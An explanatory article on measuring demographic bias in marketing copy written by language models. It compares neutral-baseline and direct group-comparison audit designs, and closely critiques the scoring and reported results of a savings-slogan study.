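# Measuring demographic bias in marketing copy written by language models against a neutral baseline

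## How targeted copy is generated and compared

Marketing copy is the written part of advertising, such as slogans, headlines, product descriptions and the text of promotional emails. Large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, now write a lot of it. In the last three months of 2025, advertisers used Google's Gemini models to create nearly 70 million "creative assets", or pieces of ads, through a text customization feature, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many of the assets anyone saw, or how many addressed a particular kind of customer.

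Advertisers often do want to address a particular kind of customer, and a model will usually oblige if the request names one. Suppose a bank needs a slogan for a savings account. Someone in its marketing department could put the request to a model in three ways:

- Write a one-sentence slogan for a savings account, aimed at women.
- Write a one-sentence slogan for a savings account, aimed at men.
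- Write a one-sentence slogan for a savings account.

Group-targeted copy is advertising text generated from a prompt (the instruction a user gives the model) that names a demographic audience, such as women or men. The neutral baseline is text generated from the same prompt with no demographic audience named. "Neutral" refers to the prompt, but the resulting text may still suit some people better than others.

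Suppose the women's slogan is about confidence and the men's slogan is about returns. We can't safely draw a conclusion about the model from this difference alone, because of the way a model produces text.

### From a prompt to a set of slogans

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary based on the prompt and the text so far, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the slogan ends. The prompt therefore shapes a probability distribution over all the slogans the model could write, and each output is one sample from it. Adding "aimed at women" to the prompt makes some slogans more likely and others less likely.

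A setting called temperature controls how varied the samples are. The software divides every score by the temperature T before turning scores into probabilities, so that the probability of token i, with score z_i, is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 the word after "Save" is "smarter" with probability 0.6, "today" with 0.3 and "boldly" with 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "smarter" almost every time. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, so "boldly" appears more often.

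A low sampling temperature can exaggerate a mild difference between groups. For example, at temperature 1 a model might choose "confidence" over "returns" in 60% of slogans for women and 40% of slogans for men, so the two sets would overlap heavily. Near temperature zero, the same model would use "confidence" in every slogan for women and "returns" in every slogan for men. Studies use different temperatures. *Towards Equitable AI* (Yilmaz and Ashqar, 2025), a study of savings slogans, used 1.0. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), an audit of climate messages aimed at men, women and four age groups, used 0.7 for two models and the default settings for a third.

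Because of random sampling, a single slogan also reveals little about bias. Suppose "empower" appears in 30% of a model's slogans for women and 20% of its slogans for men. Someone who generates one of each will find the word in both or in neither 62% of the time, and in only the men's slogan 14% of the time. With a hundred slogans for each group, the expected counts are 30 and 20, but they will still be equal or reversed about 6% of the time. Researchers can measure this random variation by running one prompt twice and comparing the two batches. The difference between those batches is the noise floor, and a gap between women's and men's copy is worth attention only if it is clearly larger.

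One way to collect enough text is to repeat each prompt, as Yilmaz and Ashqar did until they had about a hundred slogans per group. The other is to vary the request and take one output for each version. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, had a model draft 300 different requests for persuasive messages and political arguments, then made a female and a male version of each, which came to 600 texts per model tested. Repeating one prompt gives good evidence of how the model responds to that wording, but a slightly different wording might give a different result. Using many requests makes the findings less dependent on any one wording, but provides little information about each request.

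Having too few outputs can rule out some kinds of analysis. In the simplest part of Islam's audit, where prompts gave only gender, age and a position on energy policy, each model wrote 16 messages. Islam considered that too few for stable statistical tests, so looked only at broad categories of words in those messages and analyzed tone and persuasive style in a larger set of 440 messages per model.

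### The steps of an audit

An audit systematically tests what a model produces when one part of the request changes. The auditor first chooses a product and the groups to target, and these choices limit what the audit can find. For example, an ad for a savings account is more likely to mention independence, family or retirement than an ad for batteries. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had models write ads for women, men, young adults and older adults. They chose these groups partly because Meta, where they later ran the ads, breaks down results by gender and age, and partly because they wanted groups far enough apart for an effect to show. This choice leaves out people in the middle of the age range.

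The next step uses paired prompts, which are identical except for the demographic term. For example, Pauli and colleagues asked for a message persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. Since nothing else in the request differs, a consistent difference between the two sets of replies must come from that word.

The neutral version is harder to write than it looks, because a model may respond differently depending on how the audience is removed. An auditor can delete the audience, as in the bank's last request, or replace it with something general. Yilmaz and Ashqar asked for a slogan "targeting any individual", and El Fraihi and colleagues asked for an ad that would appeal to a broad audience. Both wordings still imply that the copy has a target, while deletion removes that idea. Pauli and colleagues avoided the problem by not including a neutral condition.

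A prompt that names an audience also leaves open how much the model should adapt the copy. In El Fraihi and colleagues' first round of 240 ads, some ads addressed the group outright and others showed no clear tailoring. Refining the prompts did not help much, so they sorted the tailoring they saw into three strategies: adjusting the tone, bringing in themes absent from the news article that the ad promoted, and emphasising parts of the article likely to appeal to the group. They then asked for each strategy separately, which made the ads comparable. However, ads written this way show how a model tailors when given a strategy, not how it would tailor when given only an audience.

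Auditors also have to distinguish the audience from the user. The prompt "Write a slogan aimed at women" describes the people who will read the slogan, whereas "I am a woman; write me a slogan for a savings account" describes only the person typing. Some change in the copy is expected in the first case, because the user asked for tailoring. A change in the second case means that the model responds differently to different users without being asked to. Studies of both kinds exist, and a result from one kind does not necessarily apply to the other.

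The auditor then generates the texts, keeping the model version and settings fixed. Models sometimes refuse, which can bias the sample. When Pauli and colleagues asked 13 models for political arguments aimed at women or men, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so often that the team dropped them from that part of the analysis. None of the 13 refused to write the personal messages. Slogans for savings accounts are relatively harmless, but an auditor who doesn't check for refusals could end up comparing slogans with refusal messages.

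After that the texts have to become numbers, and there are four common ways to do it.

The simplest way to compare sets of slogans is with a word list, a fixed set of words that the researcher takes to signal a theme such as empowerment. A program counts how often those words appear in each set. Anyone can check the count, but it doesn't account for context. "Support" is on both the empowerment and product-benefits lists that Yilmaz and Ashqar used, so a slogan promising round-the-clock customer support scores as empowering. Researchers often turn such counts into an odds ratio, which is the odds that a feature appears in one set of texts divided by the odds that it appears in another.

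A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score one property of a text. Islam used one classifier for formality and another that distinguishes 27 emotions plus a neutral class. Classifiers can detect a tone that doesn't come from any single word, but their accuracy depends on how closely the new text resembles their training examples. The formality classifier was trained on posts from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, so it may not score a ten-word slogan accurately.

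The third option is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts. El Fraihi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate ads from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, relevance to the audience and faithfulness to the source article. Pauli and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of texts on 19 categories, with scores from −3 to 3. The categories included agentic language, which stresses assertiveness and achievement, and communal language, which stresses warmth and relationships. Because LLM judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, the team ran every comparison in both orders, reversed the sign of the second score and averaged the two.

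The judge may share the stereotypes it is supposed to detect. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models, including GPT-4o, that judge whether an ad matches a search query. In selected comparisons, it found patterns consistent with common stereotypes, especially about gender and occupation. Matching ads to queries is a different task from rating the warmth of a slogan, so these results are a reason to check a judge rather than to discard it.

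Pauli and colleagues checked their scoring on texts from one model, Llama 3.3. They replaced gendered words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and had GPT-4o score the texts again. The pattern across the 19 categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 for both messages and arguments (1 would mean an identical ordering). When a model from another company's family scored the texts, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.81. Human readers also picked the versions written for women as warmer and those written for men as more assertive, though they answered a few broad questions instead of rating all 19 categories. Their judgments are the strongest evidence here, because two language models could easily have learned the same stereotypes from similar training text.

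The last method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts so that items with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between two embeddings measures how different the texts are. Islam applied a variant to single words, first finding the nouns and adjectives most typical of messages for men and for women, then testing whether the men's words lay closer to terms for career and power and the women's words closer to terms for family and support. However, embeddings are also derived from human writing. If "sister" already lies near "family" in the embedding, part of the score reflects the embedding rather than the messages.

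With numbers in hand, the auditor compares the sets of texts, either each group with the neutral baseline or the groups with one another.

### Difference and bias

This procedure measures differences in text. If "empower" appears in 30 of 100 slogans for women and 20 of 100 for men, anyone can verify the difference by recounting. Calling it a bias is a judgment, which requires a standard that the counts don't provide.

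In two more invented cases, a model mentions retirement more often than it otherwise would when asked for a savings slogan for people over 40, and mentions the interest rate less often when asked for one for women. A word count could show gaps of the same size in both cases. But a 50-year-old may be glad to hear about retirement, while it is hard to think of a reason women should care less about what their savings earn.

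The studies define bias differently. Yilmaz and Ashqar define it as a preference for or against someone that people see as unfair or unjustified, which is close to the everyday meaning, but they measure wording, which cannot establish unfairness on its own. Islam defines lexical bias as the disproportionate use of certain words for certain groups, so nearly any successful tailoring counts as biased. The differences that Pauli and colleagues found match gender stereotypes that psychologists and linguists had already described, and could reinforce them. Pauli and colleagues also grant that personalisation may be desirable in many applications, and they do not examine actual harm.

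There are three views on how to judge targeted copy. The first is to compare it with the neutral baseline, which is taken to show what a model writes when the prompt doesn't steer it toward any group. The second is to compare the groups directly, because equal treatment depends only on how the copy for women compares with the copy for men. The third gives more weight to the kind of difference than to its size, such as whether the copy only changes its tone, relies on a stereotype, or omits something a customer needs to know. The choice can change the result. If a model drops the interest rate from its slogans for women and men equally often but keeps it when the prompt mentions no group, comparing the slogans with the baseline shows a large difference, while comparing those for women with those for men shows none.

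## Using neutral copy as the reference point

Suppose a bank finds that a model mentions the interest rate in 40 of 100 slogans for men and 20 of 100 slogans for women. The bank can't tell from this which group's copy the model changed, so it compares both with 100 neutral slogans, which name no audience. If 40 of the neutral slogans mention the rate, naming men made no difference and naming women halved the mentions. If 20 do, naming women made no difference and naming men doubled the mentions. If 30 do, naming men raised the number and naming women lowered it. The gap is 20 slogans in all three cases, but the bank would fix each one differently.

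### The case for a baseline

Economists have made the same argument about discrimination. In *Endophilia or Exophobia*, Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh pointed out that most studies of discrimination measure only the gap between two groups and assume that the majority's outcome is the norm and the minority's is the result of discrimination. The gap could just as easily come from favouritism toward the majority. They called the distinction between discrimination and favouritism "purely semantic" unless researchers also have a neutral group for comparison.

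To get a neutral group, Feld and colleagues ran an experiment during final exams at Maastricht University's business school in June 2012, covering 1,495 exams. Supervisors put yellow sheets on the desks in the first three rows of each block, telling those students to write only their ID number on the exam. The seating plan made it effectively random who sat there, so the nameless exams should have been about as good as the others. Higher grades for a group when graders could see the names indicated favouritism, and lower grades indicated discrimination. Graders favoured students of their own nationality but did not mark down the others, and the study found neither effect for gender. Comparing grades between nationalities without the nameless exams could not have separated favouritism from discrimination.

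Exams are an easier case than slogans, though. A student has already written the answers when the grader sees the name, so hiding the name changes only what the grader knows, although the grader might still guess the student's gender from the handwriting. A model writes a new slogan each time rather than adding an audience to a finished one, and it may write for a particular sort of customer even when the prompt names nobody.

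A baseline is also useful when there are many groups. Sixteen groups make 120 pairs but need only 16 comparisons with a baseline, and all 16 results are on the same scale. An auditor can then check whether naming an income changes the copy more than naming a gender. Comparing women with men, and low earners with high earners, doesn't answer that, because the copy for both groups in a pair may have shifted from the baseline in the same direction.

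Another way to handle many groups is to average the distances between them. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *GPF-LiveNews*, did this for news. They had models explain the same news item to users who described themselves with one of 42 identity labels, such as "Catholic" or "Student". (These labels describe the user, not an audience for advertising, but the calculation would work for either.) For each set of n related labels, they turned every response into a list of numbers z, scaled to length 1, and averaged the distance between all the pairs:

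D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − z_i · z_j)

Researchers who had several responses for the same label could also subtract the average distance between those responses to remove variation that isn't due to the label. The result is a single number for how much the responses vary with the label.

D has no direction. If a model writes one kind of slogan for low earners and another for both middle and high earners, D is the same as it would be if high earners were the group that differed. Comparing the groups in pairs would show which group differs from the other two, but not whether the model changed its copy for that group or made the same change for the other two. A neutral baseline would show this. Haque and colleagues use their score to select responses for human review, which does not require a direction.

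Because all the groups share one baseline, they will all look high at once if the general slogans happen to contain unusually few empowerment words. Generating more general slogans makes this less likely. If slogans vary about equally in every condition, the variance of the difference between a group's average and the baseline's average is proportional to 1/n + 1/n₀, where n is the number of slogans per group and n₀ is the number of general slogans. With 16 groups and 1,700 slogans in total, giving every condition 100 slogans makes this sum 0.020. Giving each group 85 and the baseline 340 lowers it to about 0.015, which makes the comparisons more precise with the same total.

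The baseline can also be part of the measure. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) studied when models answering questions in the role of someone from a particular group produce caricatures. The study generated 100 outputs for each condition. One condition named both a group and a topic. Another, the baseline, kept the topic but replaced the group with a word like "person". A further condition named the group but no topic.

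They first trained a classifier to tell the group's answers from the baseline answers and tested it on answers it had not seen. If the classifier couldn't tell them apart, there was no caricature to measure. If it could, they placed the answers on an axis running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the group, and calculated

exaggeration = (s_group − s_baseline) / (s_no topic − s_baseline)

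where each s is the average position of one set of answers on the axis.

The same method could work for savings slogans aimed at women. A score of 0 would mean that the slogans read like ordinary savings slogans, the baseline, and a score of 1 would mean that they read like text about women with no product in it. If the baseline sat at −0.3 on the axis, the text with no product at 0.5 and the women's slogans at 0.1, the score would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, which is halfway between ordinary savings slogans and generic text about women. This score seems closer to what people worry about in targeted copy than the fact that two sets of slogans differ.

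In one example, Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to respond on the topic of computers and electronics. As a "person" it kept to the topic, but as a "nonbinary person" it focused on identity. The method depends on the baseline, which they warn is specific to one model and one context. For instance, English speakers often treat "person" as if it meant "man".

Finally, the baseline matches a choice that advertisers face. A bank that decides against a special slogan for women will probably show them its general slogan, not the men's one. In October 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began letting advertisers choose an age range and gender for each image or video in a group of ads. *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of Meta's examples, a financial company that might consider retirement-planning videos best for people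 aged 50 to 65 and savings-account videos best for all ages. The feature doesn't cover text, but advertisers have the same choice with slogans.

General copy may be a better choice than tailored copy. Meta's announcement gave no performance figures, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers creative targeting for ads*, noted that narrowing the audience could make it harder to reach people buying gifts. Comparing the two kinds of copy shows the advertiser what customers would gain or lose if it stopped tailoring.

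### The savings-slogan study

Yilmaz and Ashqar collected the data for such a comparison. They had ChatGPT write 100 slogans for a savings product in each of 17 conditions. One condition was the neutral baseline, for "any individual", and the other 16 each named a group defined by gender, age, marital status, income or education. No prompt combined two of these characteristics, so the study can't show how the model writes for, say, divorced women. The income brackets also omit people between $60,000 and $100,000 and between $150,000 and $250,000.

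They then counted words and phrases from four lists, one for each theme:

- Empowerment, a list of 34 terms.
- Financial language, about economic incentives, affordability and monetary value.
- Benefits and features, about what the product does.
- Demographic-specific language, or personalization, about identities, lifestyles and preferences.

Yilmaz and Ashqar gave two examples of what might indicate bias: noticeably more empowering language in slogans for women than in those for men, and a lack of financial terms in slogans for people with lower incomes.

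They summarised the counts with a percentage that they call relative bias. These are the published scores, with the total of each column added at the bottom:

| Group named in the prompt | Empowerment | Financial | Benefits and features | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.5 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Women | 14.0 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 4.02 |
| Non-binary people | 3.5 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
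| Aged 18–25 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Aged 25–40 | 2.25 | 1.65 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Aged 40+ | 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Single | 4.93 | 2.46 | 4.78 | 2.8 |
| Married | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Divorced | 8.1 | 4.98 | 9.66 | 5.67 |
| Earning $10,000–$60,000 | 4.08 | 7.68 | 3.24 | 7.2 |
| Earning $100,000–$150,000 | 2.04 | 3.84 | 1.62 | 3.6 |
| Earning $250,000+ | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| High school degree | 8.58 | 7.9 | 1.59 | 5.52 |
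| Bachelor's degree | 3.72 | 3.09 | 0.62 | 2.16 |
| Master's degree | 4.04 | 3.32 | 0.66 | 2.32 |
| PhD | 1.66 | 1.37 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Total of the column | 67.3 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 49.1 |

The most striking result is for empowerment, where women score 14.0% and men 3.5%. Yilmaz and Ashqar suggest that the model may be repeating stories in which women need empowering. They also conclude that the slogans "are not neutral", and that women, younger people, low earners and people with less education get more distinct messages than older people, high earners and people with advanced degrees.

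The table has no row for "any individual", so a reader can see that the score for women is higher than for men, but not whether either group's slogans differ from the general ones.

The word lists overlap, so a word such as "support" can raise a group's count for two themes at once. They also include "savings", which a slogan for a savings product is likely to contain whoever the audience is, so counting it partly measures how often the model names the product. "Golden years" counts as personalization, although a customer over 40 might find it thoughtful, patronising or a normal way to talk about retirement.

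Subtracting the baseline would help with "savings". If the word appears 90 times in both the women's and the general slogans, it adds nothing to the difference between them. The relative bias score doesn't subtract the baseline, so the word would still add 90 to the women's count.

### How the relative bias score works

Yilmaz and Ashqar describe the calculation in steps. They take the number of listed terms in a group's slogans, divide it by the number of terms on the list, then divide the result by the total number of terms found for that theme across all the groups. Multiplying by 100 gives a percentage:

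relative bias score = 100 × (group's count / size of word list) / total count for the theme

Suppose the women's slogans contain 60 empowerment terms, and all the slogans together contain 400. Dividing 60 by the 34 terms on the list gives about 1.76. Dividing that by 400 and multiplying by 100 gives a relative bias score of 0.44%. Without the division by 34, the result would be 15%, the share of all empowerment terms that appear in the women's slogans.

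Dividing by the theme's total already keeps themes with long lists from getting higher scores, because a longer list raises both the group's count and the total. Dividing by the list size as well, which is meant to serve the same purpose, pushes the scores for long lists too low. For example, if women accounted for 15% of each theme's total, their score would be 0.44% for a theme with 34 terms on its list and 0.88% for a theme with 17. The model would seem to stress the second theme twice as much for women, when only the length of the list differed.

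The baseline has no special role in the formula. At most, the terms in the "any individual" slogans are part of the total, along with everyone else's. Suppose the women's slogans contain 60 empowerment terms, the men's contain 15, and the slogans for all 16 named groups contain 400. The table below shows each group's share of the total for two possible baselines, without dividing by list size.

| Terms in the general slogans | Women's share | Men's share | Women's count compared with the baseline | Men's count compared with the baseline |
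|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 3.7% | 6 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| 60 | 13.0% | 3.3% | The same | A quarter as high |

When the general slogans contain 10 empowerment terms, the model adds a lot of empowerment language for women. When they contain 60, it leaves the women's copy unchanged and removes empowerment language for men. The shares hardly change between the two cases, and women's share is four times men's in both. So the score can't be used to tell whether the model is adding empowerment language for women or removing it for men, which was the purpose of the baseline.

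### The published scores do not fit the formula

The printed formula also has a maximum. The total includes the group's own count, so the count divided by the total is at most 1. Since the empowerment list has 34 terms, the highest possible empowerment score is 100/34, or about 2.94%. A group could reach this only if every occurrence of an empowerment term in the study were in its slogans.

Under the formula, the empowerment scores for all the groups together could not exceed 2.94%, but the 16 published scores add up to 67.3%. The score for women alone is 14.0%, nearly five times the maximum. Nine other groups also exceed it, including men at 3.5%.

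Yilmaz and Ashqar illustrate the first step of the calculation with a hypothetical group whose slogans contain 17 empowerment terms, which gives 17/34, or 0.5. For that group to score 14%, the total for all the groups would have to be about 3.6 terms, fewer than the 17 in that group alone.

The scores may be plain shares of the total. This would happen if the total had also been divided by the size of the list, since the two divisions would cancel out. A score of 14.0% for women would then be possible. It would mean that the women's slogans contained 14% of all the empowerment terms, compared with about 5.9% if the terms were spread evenly over 17 conditions.

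But then the shares have to add up to 100%. The 16 groups in the table account for about 67% of the empowerment terms, 50% of the financial terms, 53% of the benefits terms and 49% of the personalization terms. Only the "any individual" condition is missing from the table, so its 100 slogans would have to contain the remaining 33%, 50%, 47% and 51%, approximately. That is roughly 8 times as many empowerment terms as the average named group has, and 14 to 17 times as many for each of the other themes.

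The result is especially odd for personalization, where slogans aimed at nobody in particular would contain more language about specific identities and lifestyles than the slogans for all 16 named groups combined. It would also reverse the study's conclusion, because the general copy would have by far the most of every theme.

Leaving the baseline out of the total doesn't help, because the 16 shares should then add up to 100% by themselves. Calculating the shares separately for gender, age and so on doesn't help either, because the shares for the three gender groups should then add up to 100% for each theme. Their empowerment scores add up to only 21.0%, and those of the three age groups to only 7.5%.

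So it isn't clear what 14.0% is a percentage of. It isn't the share of women's slogans that contain an empowerment word, and it doesn't mean that women get 14% more empowerment language than someone else.

### The same ratios in every theme

One could ignore the percentages and use only the ratios between groups. Within a theme, every group's count is divided by the same numbers, so the ratio of two scores should equal the ratio of the two counts. On this basis, the slogans for women contain four times as many empowerment terms as those for men.

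However, the ratio of women's scores to men's is also about 4 to 1 for financial language, benefits and personalization. Men and non-binary people have identical scores in all four themes. In every theme, the scores for the three age groups, from youngest to oldest, are in the ratio 5:3:2, and those for the three income groups, from lowest to highest, are in the ratio 6:3:1. These age and income ratios are exact to the last printed digit.

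Education and marital status show some of the same regularity. In three of the themes, people with a high school degree score about 2.56 times as high as those with a bachelor's degree, and in empowerment they score about 2.31 times as high. Divorced people score about 2.02 times as high as single people in the same three themes, and about 1.64 times as high in empowerment. The scores for married people don't follow a fixed pattern.

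Separate counts of different words would not normally give the same ratio for all four themes. Suppose a model's slogans for the three age groups contained, on average, 50, 30 and 20 terms from a theme. Because the model samples its words at random, each count would typically vary by about 4 to 7 terms from one batch to the next. A ratio of exactly 5:3:2 could turn up once, but four themes with different word lists should give somewhat different ratios. The words the themes share would make their ratios more alike, but not identical unless the lists were nearly the same.

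Whatever produced these ratios, they don't support the claim that the slogans emphasise different themes for different groups. The empowerment score is about 2.45 times the financial score for both women and men. If the scores reflect the counts, the women's slogans contain four times as many listed terms of every kind as the men's. They would have to be much longer than the men's or much more densely packed with those terms.

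The same is true of age. Young adults have a high score for benefits and features (10.5%), which Yilmaz and Ashqar take as a sign that younger people see more messages about a product's advantages. But benefits and features is also the highest-scoring theme for the two older groups, by the same proportion.

### The scores and the plots disagree

Yilmaz and Ashqar did use the baseline in another comparison. For each theme, they plotted the cumulative distribution of terms for each group alongside the one for "any individual". If the plot shows terms per slogan, the height of a curve at 2 is the proportion of slogans with two terms or fewer, so a group with more terms has a lower curve.

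They chose the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare these curves. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between two curves:

D = max over x of |F_group(x) − F_baseline(x)|

If 50% of the general slogans and 30% of the women's slogans contain no empowerment terms, the gap at zero is 0.20, and D is at least that large. The test's p-value is the probability of getting a D at least as large as the observed one if both sets of slogans came from the same distribution.

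There are 64 possible comparisons with the baseline, one for each of the 16 groups in each of the four themes. The discussion of the results gives no D value or p-value for any of them. It describes the curves in words, mostly comparing the named groups with one another, and calls the differences disparities or biases. A reader can't tell from this which gaps are larger than chance would produce.

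The descriptions cover 18 combinations of a theme and a demographic attribute. Eight of these agree with the relative bias scores: all five for empowerment, and those for age, marital status and education in personalization. The other ten conflict with the scores:

| Theme | Attribute | Who has the highest relative bias score | How the text describes the plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Gender | Women, at four times men's score | Men get more than women |
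| Financial | Age | People aged 18–25 | Older groups get more |
| Financial | Income | The lowest earners | Higher earners get more |
| Financial | Education | People with a high school degree | People with advanced degrees get more |
| Benefits | Gender | Women, at four times men's score | Men get more than women |
| Benefits | Age | People aged 18–25 | Older groups get more |
| Benefits | Marital status | Divorced people | Married and single people get more |
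| Benefits | Income | The lowest earners, at six times the highest earners' score | No difference |
| Benefits | Education | People with a high school degree, at nearly six times the PhD score | No difference |
| Personalization | Income | The lowest earners | Higher earners get more |

We can check whether the scores and the curves could both be right. The scores depend on the total number of terms, and the curves show how those terms are spread over the slogans. The average number of terms per slogan is the proportion of slogans with at least one term, plus the proportion with at least two, plus the proportion with at least three, and so on. Both groups have 100 slogans, so if the men's curve shows more financial terms at every point, the men's total must also be higher.

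The total and the curves can show bias in different directions only if the curves cross. For example, each of 100 slogans for men might contain one financial term, while half of the 100 slogans for women contain none. For the women's total to be four times the men's, the other 50 slogans would need to average eight financial terms each, which would be unusual for a slogan.

The conflict between the plots and the scores affects the practical conclusions. In their discussion, Yilmaz and Ashqar rely on the plots. They worry that people with lower incomes and less education see less financial language and could miss useful information, which they give as an example of possible bias. According to the scores, though, the lowest earners get six times as much financial language as the highest earners. A bank that wanted to treat low earners fairly could not tell from the study whether its slogans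 for them needed more financial language or already had the most.

### What a reader can still conclude

The empowerment finding is the best supported. The scores and the plots both show that ChatGPT used more empowerment terms for women than for men, and more for younger people, divorced people, low earners and people with a high school degree. But both come from the same slogans and word list, so they aren't independent evidence. The direction of the differences is plausible, but the 4 to 1 ratio is much less certain because the same ratio appears in every other theme and the scores don't fit their formula.

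Other research supports this only indirectly. Islam found that three models wrote more warmly for women and more assertively for men. But empowering language is not the same as warm language, and a slogan urging women to take control of their money could well count as assertive.

The agreement on personalization for younger people, divorced people and people with a high school degree is weaker evidence, because it depends on which stock phrases are on the list. The findings on financial language and benefits should not be used until someone resolves the contradictions. The study also doesn't establish how far any group's copy is from the baseline, even for empowerment, because the table leaves out the general slogans and the text gives no test results.

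These problems come from the analysis, not from the use of a baseline. A recount of the same 1,700 slogans could average the number of empowerment terms per slogan for each group and subtract the average for "any individual". If the women's slogans averaged 0.6 terms, the men's 0.3 and the general ones 0.3, then the model added empowerment language for women but not for men. Comparing two random halves of the general slogans would give a rough noise floor, although a gap between two sets of 50 varies more than a gap between two sets of 100. The result would still apply only to one kind of financial product and to the version of ChatGPT that wrote these slogans.

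## Comparing groups directly with each other

Suppose a bank's slogans for women mention the interest rate as often as its general slogans do, while its slogans for men mention it twice as often. Comparing the women's slogans with the baseline would show no difference, even though women who see them learn less about the account than men do. If one of these women complained, it would be odd for the bank to reply that the general slogans are no more informative, because her complaint is about how the bank treats women compared with men.

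### The case for leaving out the baseline

Equal treatment is a relation between groups, so a third set of texts can't change whether women and men get it.

Without a baseline, researchers also don't have to decide how to word a neutral prompt, or whether the resulting copy suits one group better than another. In paired prompts, "aimed at women" and "aimed at men" are equally specific, and neither has to count as the norm.

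A direct comparison also removes the effect of naming an audience at all. Suppose a model's general slogans contain b empowerment terms on average. Naming any audience adds t, naming women adds a further w, and naming men adds a further m. Then

women's copy − baseline = t + w

men's copy − baseline = t + m

women's copy − men's copy = w − m

If t is 0.2, w is 0.1 and m is 0, the women's slogans contain 0.3 more terms than the baseline, but two-thirds of that would have appeared for any named audience. Comparing the women's slogans with the men's gives 0.1, the part that depends on gender.

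Pairing also makes the estimated gap between groups more precise. A request for help with a sick pet will get a warm reply whichever group the reply is written for, and comparing two replies to the same request cancels out that shared warmth. If the request accounts for three-quarters of the variance in scores, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated gap to a quarter of what it would be with different requests for each group. An auditor can also pair each group's reply with a baseline reply to the same request, so this advantage is not a reason to drop the baseline.

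Paired prompts isolate the effect of a word, which may differ from the effect of the group it indicates. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) studied how models describe themselves when told to take on a demographic identity. The descriptions contained fewer stereotyped words when the prompt conveyed the identity through a name or an interview format than when it used an explicit label. A bank that asks for a slogan "for customers like Maria" might therefore see a smaller gap between groups than an auditor who writes "for women".

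The layout of a comparison can affect the result as much as the groups in it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect. But the models favoured the candidate listed first by as much as any demographic effect in the study. They also nearly always identified an audit that made its purpose obvious. The study tested decisions rather than marketing copy, but its results suggest asking for the women's and men's slogans in separate conversations, so that the two requests never appear together.

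### What a gap leaves open

A direct comparison, w − m, doesn't show which group's copy the model changed, whereas a comparison with a baseline does. The direct comparison also leaves out any effect that naming an audience has on everyone's copy, because that effect, t, cancels out.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of student writing done with the help of a language model, has a good example. A model wrote essays based on biographies of men and women, 400 for each combination of gender and prompt, and a classifier measured the share of agentic sentences. With a prompt designed to be biased, the share was 0.631 for men and 0.288 for women. From this gap alone, one might guess that the model had exaggerated the men's assertiveness. With a neutral prompt, however, the shares were 0.610 and 0.591. The biased prompt had barely changed the essays about men, and had halved the agentic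 share in those about women. ("Neutral" here means that the prompt didn't push the model in a gendered direction. The biographies still had a man or a woman as their subject.)

This missing information matters in practice when someone tries to close the gap. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) had a model rewrite pairs of climate messages to make them more alike. The pairs came from Islam's earlier audit, which had no neutral versions, so nothing showed which message in a pair had moved away from neutral. Islam therefore compared several policies for choosing what to edit. A separate model then rated how different the two messages still were, from 0 to 3. For gender, always editing the less forceful message lowered the average rating by 0.009, and editing both lowered it by 0.027. Both averages include pairs that the process left unchanged, but the improvements are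 small either way.

A direct comparison between groups does not show whether a gap closed because one group's copy improved or because the other's got worse. The bank could close its gap by adding the interest rate to the women's slogans or by deleting it from the men's, and both changes would get the same score.

### Persuasive messages to women and men

Pauli and colleagues directly compared texts addressed to women with texts addressed to men for 13 models, using 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments. When asked to persuade a sibling to learn a language together, Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that it could be "a game-changer" for their careers, and to a sister that they would spend "quality time together".

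This table lists the 19 categories that the judge, GPT-4o, scored, and shows which ones tended to differ in the same direction across models:

| Type of category | Higher in texts for women | Higher in texts for men | Others scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical appeals | Emotion | Logic | Credibility |
| Principles of persuasion | Liking | | Reciprocity, commitment, authority, scarcity, social proof |
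| Orientation | Communal | Agentic | |
| Goals | Relational | Instrumental (getting something done) | Identity |
| Tone | Affectionate, polite | Direct | Formal, playful |

On the judge's scale from −3 to 3, a positive score meant that the first text had more of the category. If ε_a is the score with the women's text first and ε_b the score with the men's text first, the score for the pair is

ε = (ε_a − ε_b) / 2

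If the judge scores affection as 2 with the women's text first and −1 with the men's text first, the pair scores 1.5. A judge that favoured whichever text came first by one point would give 1 both times, and the pair would score 0.

The mean difference for category j is the average over all n pairs:

D_j = (1/n) × Σ_i ε_i

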